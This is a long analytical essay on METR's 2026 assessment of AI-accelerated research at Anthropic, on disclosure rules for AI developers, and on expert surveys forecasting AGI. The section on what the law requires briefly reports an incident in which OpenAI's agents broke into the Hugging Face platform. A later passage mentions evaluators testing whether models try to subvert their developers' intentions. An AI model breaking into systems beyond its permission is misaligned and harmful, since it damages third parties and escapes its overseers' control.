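The change from 1.7x to 1.9x is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The unreleased models matter more because they help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose scores had been rising by 14 points a year and the pace doubled in October 2025. By April 2026 the best model would be 7 points above the old trend, but a single breakthrough worth 7 points would have put it in the same place. By October 2026 the best model would be 14 points above the old trend if the pace had doubled, but still only 7 points above it after a single breakthrough.

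Mythos Preview came out near the middle of that year, when the two explanations were hard to tell apart. The later internal models were so far above the old trend that a lasting change became the more likely explanation.

### Why METR credited AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but compute that grows at a steady rate raises the index at a steady rate. Compute could have caused the acceleration only if its own growth rate had risen.

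Training compute would have had to grow about 58-fold in a year to produce a 1.9x acceleration by itself. This assumes, as in Greenblatt's formula, that compute normally triples each year and accounts for a third of progress. Compute would then have to contribute 3.7 times as much as usual, which means growing by a factor of 3^3.7. Few companies could do that without anyone outside noticing, so the part of METR's attribution that concerns compute is probably the easiest to accept.

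Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments, which could speed up research even if the largest training runs grew no faster than before. METR saw compute figures for many parts of the company, but the finding about training compute does not show how much of the acceleration extra experiments might explain.

METR also considered causes other than AI, such as a wave of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. These may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted, according to 80,000 Hours. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share then grew. By October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it called this judgement substantially uncertain.

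The 80% applies to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not to all of its progress. The pace rose from 1x to 1.9x. If AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If AI caused 50% of the increase, that factor would be only 1.3x. This matters because Anthropic's policy concerns whether AI could account for a doubling, not just whether progress has sped up.

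METR based the attribution partly on eliminating other explanations, so the attribution could be wrong if METR overlooked one. METR also had direct evidence of heavy AI use. Staff said AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said METR's view, in summary, was that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

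### Twelve times as productive

The most striking numbers came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Anthropic's earlier surveys had both problems. The polls and interviews were consistent with a doubling in the speed of overall progress, but also with several other speeds.

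The 12x figure does not establish how much AI speeds up progress, because the two conversion rules from April give different answers. Anthropic estimated in April that the rate of progress would double at an uplift of about 40x. If that rate rises with a fixed power of uplift, 12x makes progress 1.6 times as fast, which happens to match the contribution of AI implied by METR's 80%. Greenblatt's formula turns 12x into 2.9x, far above METR's estimate. But the formula would also give 1.6x if the true serial labour acceleration were about 3.2x and staff were overstating it almost fourfold.

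METR's result therefore fits Anthropic's rule if employees estimate their own productivity accurately, and Greenblatt's if they don't. METR's trials and surveys give some reason to suspect that their estimates are inaccurate. The comparison is rough either way, because the 12x figure is for autumn 2026, while the slope covers a whole year in which AI was becoming more useful.

### Reasons to move the estimate up or down

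METR gave several reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. If a normal rate for that period would have been 20% higher, the 1.9x would fall to about 1.6x. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. And the AECI mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on other work people want it to do.

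The last of these seems to me the most serious for anyone forecasting superintelligence. It seems less serious for someone forecasting automated research, because much of research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. But research also involves choosing which experiments to run, and few benchmarks measure that well.

METR also had reasons to think it might be underestimating the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen again, so a twelve-month average may lag behind the current pace. Automating more research tasks could raise that pace further. The AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

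The reasons for a lower estimate mostly concern the past year, while the reasons for a higher one are largely about where the trend is going, so they do not simply cancel out. A reader could accept a figure of 1.5x for the past year and still expect progress to be more than twice as fast by mid-2027.

METR's finding about bottlenecks matters more for that question than the 1.9x figure does. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded from this, and from the lack of strongly diminishing returns, that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it said it was not confident in the assessment, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

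If METR is right about experiment compute, a ceiling on progress from limited compute is a less plausible explanation of Anthropic's 40x. In the CES version of Greenblatt's formula with an elasticity of about 0.55, limited experiment compute caps overall progress at 2.13 times its normal speed. A company already making progress 1.6 times as fast with AI's help would be approaching that cap, and its researchers should be waiting for compute increasingly often. METR apparently found no such shortage coming within a year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence against such a ceiling is.

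### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared what Anthropic knew in the summer with what it told the public. On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering events up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research "low", though with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

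METR received a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that calling the result roughly two would have informed readers better than calling it less than two, Brinsa reports.

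The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but gave readers a poor idea of the odds. If the estimate of 1.97x were equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be almost a 50% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high, so its own probability was presumably lower, but readers of the sentence would have had no reason to suspect that the company was so close to its threshold.

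METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold by the time METR published.

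These judgements are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold to trigger stronger precautions before research automation became catastrophic. A company can therefore pass it while the present danger remains low. For the same reason, it matters when a result near the threshold is reported only as below it. If people outside the company had known in August that the result was close, they would have had reason to ask whether the stronger precautions were ready.

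Anthropic gave METR the private report that made this comparison possible, though its rules did not require it to in this case. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps oversee its mission, could have requested an external review but had not.

### What readers have to take on trust

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. It could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

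Readers can see the estimated acceleration, its confidence interval and how much the estimate changed under other analysis choices, but they cannot rerun the internal benchmarks on the unreleased models. They have even less information about the 80% figure and the claim about bottlenecks. For these, they have METR's conclusions and a general account of the evidence, but most of the reasoning is missing. KSL reports that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

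METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence therefore may not be more alarming or more conclusive than the published part, although Mowshowitz takes METR to imply that it makes a stronger case. Someone who read the full 100 pages might find more reasons for the 80% and also have less confidence in it.

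METR wrote that the assessment was not transparent about the evidence and left the public too dependent on METR's judgement.

### Trade secrets and second opinions

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement on the day of publication, reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. He added that they could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had got this trade-off right, but said the company was still weighing it up.

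The roadmap argument is stronger than it may sound, because an analysis of bottlenecks might help a competitor, just as a description of a training technique would. If Anthropic's records showed that extra experiment compute still produced large gains, competitors would know to buy more of it. Safety and commercial interest are both reasons for the same redactions here, so an outsider can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

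The argument is much weaker against confidential disclosure. Anthropic could keep a technique from competitors and still show the evidence to a second team of reviewers or to government officials. Brinsa objects that METR controlled the conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence, and wants an audit that another team could repeat. Others want at least the US Congress to see the full report, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, although he prefers the redacted report to none and credits the company for allowing the investigation.

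A second team would be useful even if METR had done everything right. METR's staff disagreed about evidence they had all seen, so another competent group might well put AI's share at 50% instead of 80%. Readers would then have some idea of how much the estimate depended on who made it.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations, but AI companies give it access and free tokens (credits for running their models), which could compromise its independence. METR's *Featured Research* lists partnerships with most of the leading companies. Anthropic supplied tokens for this assessment, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. The access probably matters more than the tokens, because a company might not invite back an evaluator that offended it.

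METR's findings do not suggest that it was trying to please Anthropic. While the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published its judgement that Anthropic had understated its acceleration and might already have crossed its own threshold. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down because AI was helping to build its successors, and METR's main conclusion supported that message. Perhaps the best evidence of METR's good faith is that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

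McCandlish presented the assessment as an argument for letting evaluators work inside AI companies permanently, something Anthropic had promised separately. That access has been more limited than the promise suggested. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it is not fully employee-like, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### Anthropic's own numbers

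McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Readers can compare METR's estimate with several figures that the company had produced before he made that promise:

| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2x |
| Anthropic's August risk report, private version | Just below 2x, plausibly more |
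| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5x |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| METR, November | 1.9x |

The numbers are closer than the argument about them might suggest, but they do not all measure the same thing. Anthropic's private August estimate was of how much faster research was going than it would have without AI. METR's 1.9x compares the recent improvement in models with the earlier trend, whatever the cause. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's figure for AI's effect is about 1.6x, which is lower than Anthropic's August estimate. METR could therefore criticise Anthropic for understating the acceleration while estimating a smaller effect from AI than the private report did. The uncertainty in the 80% could easily account for that difference, however.

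In September Anthropic had also proposed regular measures of the pace of AI development. One was the share of its research led by Claude, which stood at 26%. Another was the share of computing power that went to safety, which Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts at 6% of the compute used for AI research in one week of July. Neither number measures the speed of progress, but both could help explain it if Anthropic published them regularly, because outsiders could then see whether the slope of the AECI rises as Claude leads more of the research.

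McCandlish had also promised new safety and security measures, and Amodei described some on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Models 2, 3 and 4 had finished training roughly one or two months apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait takes up a quarter to a half of the time between models.

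## Laws and proposals on what developers should disclose

METR could study Anthropic's acceleration because the company gave it access, and Anthropic then decided how much of the evidence others would see. Whether outsiders can check the next developer's forecast depends on what the law requires that developer to disclose and what else it agrees to share.

### Four things a company could publish

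A company can publish any part of its forecasting work and keep the rest private. The parts are the model's structure, its parameter values (such as the exponent on labour or the returns parameter r), the raw data those values come from (including benchmark scores, computing budgets and survey answers), and the resulting forecast, usually a date or a probability.

| What the company publishes | What competitors learn | What an assessor can test |
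|---|---|---|
| Structure | Which broad inputs the company thinks matter | Whether the model omits something or makes a mistaken assumption |
| Parameter values | How the company rates more chips against more researchers | Whether the conclusion follows, and which value moves it most |
| Raw data | How far along the company is, and sometimes how it got there | Whether the parameter values are right |
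| Forecast | Roughly when the company expects stronger models | Very little until the date arrives |

Companies mostly publish forecasts, which are the type of disclosure that helps an assessor least in the short run. Anthropic published its 40x figure without the structure or parameters of the model behind it, so at least five different sets of assumptions could reproduce it. AI 2027 published its full model, and within weeks an outsider had found faults in it without seeing any company's private data.

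### Publishing a model without publishing methods

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt asked Anthropic to write up its modelling and said an informal write-up would be fine. If the model is simple, a company has only weak grounds to object that even this would help its competitors. Greenblatt's formula, which contains labour, experiment compute and training compute, is already public. If Anthropic used the same formula, saying so would reveal no research method.

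Publishing parameter ranges reveals a little more. Suppose Anthropic had written that it used this formula with a labour exponent between 0.25 and 0.35. If research accounts for two thirds of progress, doubling the overall pace would take between 14 and 39 times as much labour. Readers would have seen that Anthropic considered experiment compute a much tighter constraint than Greenblatt does, and that 40x was at the very edge of its range. Competitors would have learned that Anthropic valued extra chips more than extra staff. That might influence how they spend money, but they wouldn't learn how to train a better model, and they presumably have their own estimates.

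The objection gets stronger as the model gets more detailed. If a company modelled pretraining, reinforcement learning and data generation separately, each with its own bottleneck, competitors could see from the parameters where it expected the next gains. This may be part of why Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. So a company can probably publish the form and ranges of a coarse model safely, but not those of a detailed one.

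Readers also need to know how the company measured its parameters. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines an algorithm that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A company that compares old and new algorithms only at today's scale credits its researchers with the full 4x, although most of the gain appeared because training runs grew. That part of the gain would not be available in an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power, so the company's estimate of r would be too high. A company that measured every few months would have credited the algorithm with 1.1x when it was new and added nothing later. Davidson guesses that companies do measure this often, which would make the distortion small, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. Even disclosing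 only how often they measure, and at what scale, would help without revealing any algorithm.

### Kaplan's correction to estimates of Claude's training compute

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gave compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share with the public. Seven weeks later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a history of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took more. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that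 the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

The error matters because outsiders use training compute to work out how fast algorithms improve. They estimate the growth in a model's effective compute, divide it by the growth in training compute, and credit the rest to better algorithms. For the year of ninefold growth in Anthropic's policy, an outsider might attribute a factor of 3 to training compute and a factor of 3 to algorithms. If training compute had grown by a factor of only 1.5, algorithms would have improved sixfold, and research would account for about 82% of the year's progress on a log scale instead of half. Research at 2.15 times its normal speed would then make overall progress 1.9 times as fast instead of 1.6.

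But if outsiders had overestimated every year's models by the same factor, their estimate of growth would still be right and this calculation would not change. A ceiling on most of one year's models doesn't show whether their error was the same every year. The ceiling may not cover the strongest models either. In a comment on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10^26 operations. Still, the public now has some evidence for METR's claim that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Until December, that claim was based on figures only METR had seen.

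Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's loss figures in November and proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on development. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them anyway.

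These figures also show how raw data can mislead someone who lacks a model of what they mean. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast in 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but that measures of capability have not sped up nearly as much. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, better than the 0.902 of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet GPT-4.5 scores lower on Anthropic's capability index, at 137 compared with 149 for o3, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

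### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The law covers developers that have trained a model above that threshold and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

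None of these duties requires a forecast or a measure of how much AI speeds up the company's research. A company might discuss either in its summaries to the state, but the public doesn't see those. It can redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes what it removed and why.

Kaplan's disclosure exposed another gap, because a model below the threshold does not count as a frontier model however capable it is. McCandlish said that because regulation relied on the threshold, it did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects this would affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

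New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Neither appears to require forecasts or measures of internal speed-up. Audits could still reveal some of this information if auditors checked how a company had applied its own thresholds, but that depends on which document they audit. Anthropic's test for doubled progress is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company also has a separate "frontier compliance framework". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports the critic Nathan Calvin's claim that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. An auditor who used only that framework might never examine the speed-up.

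The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a forecast. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but signatories have to justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. In the terms used above, the Code covers the forecast and at least part of the structure.

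However, the estimate goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information. The company also chooses its own tiers. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider, but a company with no tier for it would not have to give a forecast about it. The Code also does not require a measure of uplift or of the overall progress speed-up.

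### Metrics that could settle particular disputes

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, several of which would measure inputs that forecasters now guess. Automated tracking of how researchers spend their time may be the most useful for disputes about uplift. In Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code output, researchers now spend 17% of their time coding if the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 0.5, and 50% if it is 1. If a company published the actual share, readers could see which elasticity fits better, and the company would reveal almost nothing about its methods.

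A breakdown of how Anthropic uses its computing power would help with a bigger disagreement, over how much of the company's acceleration comes from AI. METR puts AI's share at 80%. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that the share falls below 50% if experiment compute rose in step with uplift, because the extra compute would explain some of the acceleration.

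In Greenblatt's formula, an overall speed-up of 1.9x requires research to go about 2.35 times as fast, which happens if labour and experiment compute both grow to 2.35 times their usual levels. With the extra labour alone, research would go 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 times. AI would then account directly for 0.4 of the 0.9 increase, or about 44%. One could still credit AI with the rest, because it gave Anthropic a reason to provide more compute. But a government deciding whether to limit experiment compute would want to know the two effects separately. Checking whether compute did rise in step with uplift requires Anthropic's records.

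Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the compute breakdown confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. This would protect each company's strategy, but could also hide the most important case, in which one company pulls ahead while the industry average looks moderate. For example, METR found an acceleration of 1.9x at Anthropic, but 1.4x when it included models from all developers.

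Their list also includes tests of AI on research tasks, which are easy to publish and not very sensitive. But these tests are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's September measures of AI-led research and compute use come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic said outside evaluators would verify such measures. Outsiders could eventually use the compute figures to test Tadepalli's argument, but only if Anthropic separated experiments from training runs and published the figures for several periods, since one snapshot can't show a change.

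Surveys standardised across companies would measure uplift directly. Greenblatt wants system cards to give the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say when a survey was low effort. He also wants them to include the views of key individuals, such as Kaplan's own estimate of serial labour acceleration. Publishing that estimate would do a company little harm, since a single number reveals no technique. Staff tend to overrate their own speed, and standard wording would not remove this or other flaws in staff surveys. But if staff at every company made the same error, outsiders could still compare companies and follow changes over time.

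A review across companies is feasible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about trends in the pace of progress. METR was studying the risk from misaligned agents, but a review of forecasts would need much of the same information. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argued for assessing whole companies periodically instead of one model at its release. Periodic assessment would also suit forecasts, because an assessor needs several models to measure the rate of progress.

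### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow checks and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

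Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications under this arrangement. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. The terms for METR's separate acceleration study let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed in November might therefore have stayed in under the newer terms, unless the categories are broader than these examples suggest.

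OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would seriously restrict a study of acceleration, since METR's work at Anthropic drew on about 15 interviews.

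The four claims Apollo will test, however, concern whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice, not acceleration. METR's October proposal is also about alignment. It describes how to investigate the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. For this, METR wants access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI has said that METR's work there will be narrower than the proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The access METR wants would also help with forecasts, because evaluators could rerun the internal benchmarks instead of accepting the company's scores.

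All of these arrangements are voluntary, and some evaluators have business ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions relying on private review. Auditors normally check structured claims by accepted methods, but the study of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Private review of take-off forecasts has the same limits. An evaluator with full access can confirm how much experiment compute a company used, but cannot settle in private whether Cobb–Douglas or CES is the better equation, because economists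 and forecasters outside the company still disagree. A company could get both kinds of check by publishing its model's structure and parameter ranges for anyone to criticise, and showing the underlying data to evaluators.

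## Expert panels and what their answers depend on

Few outsiders will ever see the records that METR saw at Anthropic, so governments and journalists who want an independent forecast often turn to panels of people without special access. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for collecting judgements from such panels in a structured way. Small decisions by the organisers about whom to invite or how to phrase a question can move the forecast date by decades.

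### How a panel produces a date

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, invites people who have recently published in the field's leading conferences and journals. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 of them took part in October 2023. Each person answered once, independently.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys the same panel repeatedly over three years. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have forecast unusually accurately in the past. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments and others on a public forecasting website.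 Experts also write down their reasons, and in the first three waves they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, relied much more on discussion. Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and could revise their answers. Each team wrote up its main arguments. Discussion can correct a misread question or a missed fact, but months of it did little to reduce the two groups' disagreement about the risks of AI.

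The organisers then have to combine the answers. In the AI Impacts survey, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst has to use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's three points and to merge the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

Suppose three experts put the chance of some milestone by 2030 at 2%, 10% and 60%. The median is 10%, the mean is 24%, and averaging the odds geometrically gives 13%. The highest estimate raises the mean a lot, while the median would stay the same even if that estimate were 99%. The choice of average also matters in the latest AI Impacts survey, where researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%.

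Adamczewski prefers to report a range and show how much experts disagree. He pools the 2023 survey's questions about automating all tasks and all occupations, and finds that the median expert thought such automation 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, a spread that a single median year would hide.

### The conditions behind a median of 2050

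The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of its LEAP survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

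The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, but both dates assume that it happens before 2100. Both groups put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
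| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, not 2050. The calculation is approximate because the institute took each median separately, so there may be no expert who holds all of these views. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. In an earlier wave, reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%.

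LEAP's panelists were also forecasting their own opinions, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of them agree that it exists. A panelist who expects the technology in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should therefore answer 2040. A footnote in the institute's post adds to the confusion by describing the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than the main definition in one way and easier in another.

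Despite its title, the post measures the change since the first wave in AI's expected impact, not in the expected date of AGI. Panelists rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Following the same people matters because, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* points out, an aggregate forecast can move just because different people are making it. The shift was modest, with about 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one.

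The panel's short-range forecasts may help explain its late date for AGI. When polling began, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

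Their forecast for 2026 looked doubtful before the survey closed. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened, so the 1.5-hour baseline was already out of date by then, though the published measurements did not yet show it.

### Sixty-nine years between tasks and occupations

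The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median was 2047. It asked others about the full automation of labour, or when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median was 2116.

The gap is very hard to make sense of. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, so respondents who followed the instructions were not forecasting deployment.

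The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. People who received the occupations version began by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give a later date for the whole economy. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suspects that respondents had not thought their answers through. Together, the medians imply that for two human generations AI could do everything, including AI research, better and more cheaply than people without being able to take over every job.

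Mowshowitz's explanation seems at least partly right, and it counts against both dates. A reader can't justify keeping 2047 and discarding 2116, because the answers don't show which group had thought harder.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked some people for the year by which a milestone would be 50% likely, and others for the milestone's probability by a fixed year. The fixed-year form tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) also found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked.

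A newer round came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports medians of 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, so the gap has narrowed to 56 years. The median for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in 2022. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to the new round. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. It collected the answers in December 2024, so the 2042 median reflects what researchers thought almost two years before the results came out.

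LEAP has had a different problem with wording. In its first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios.

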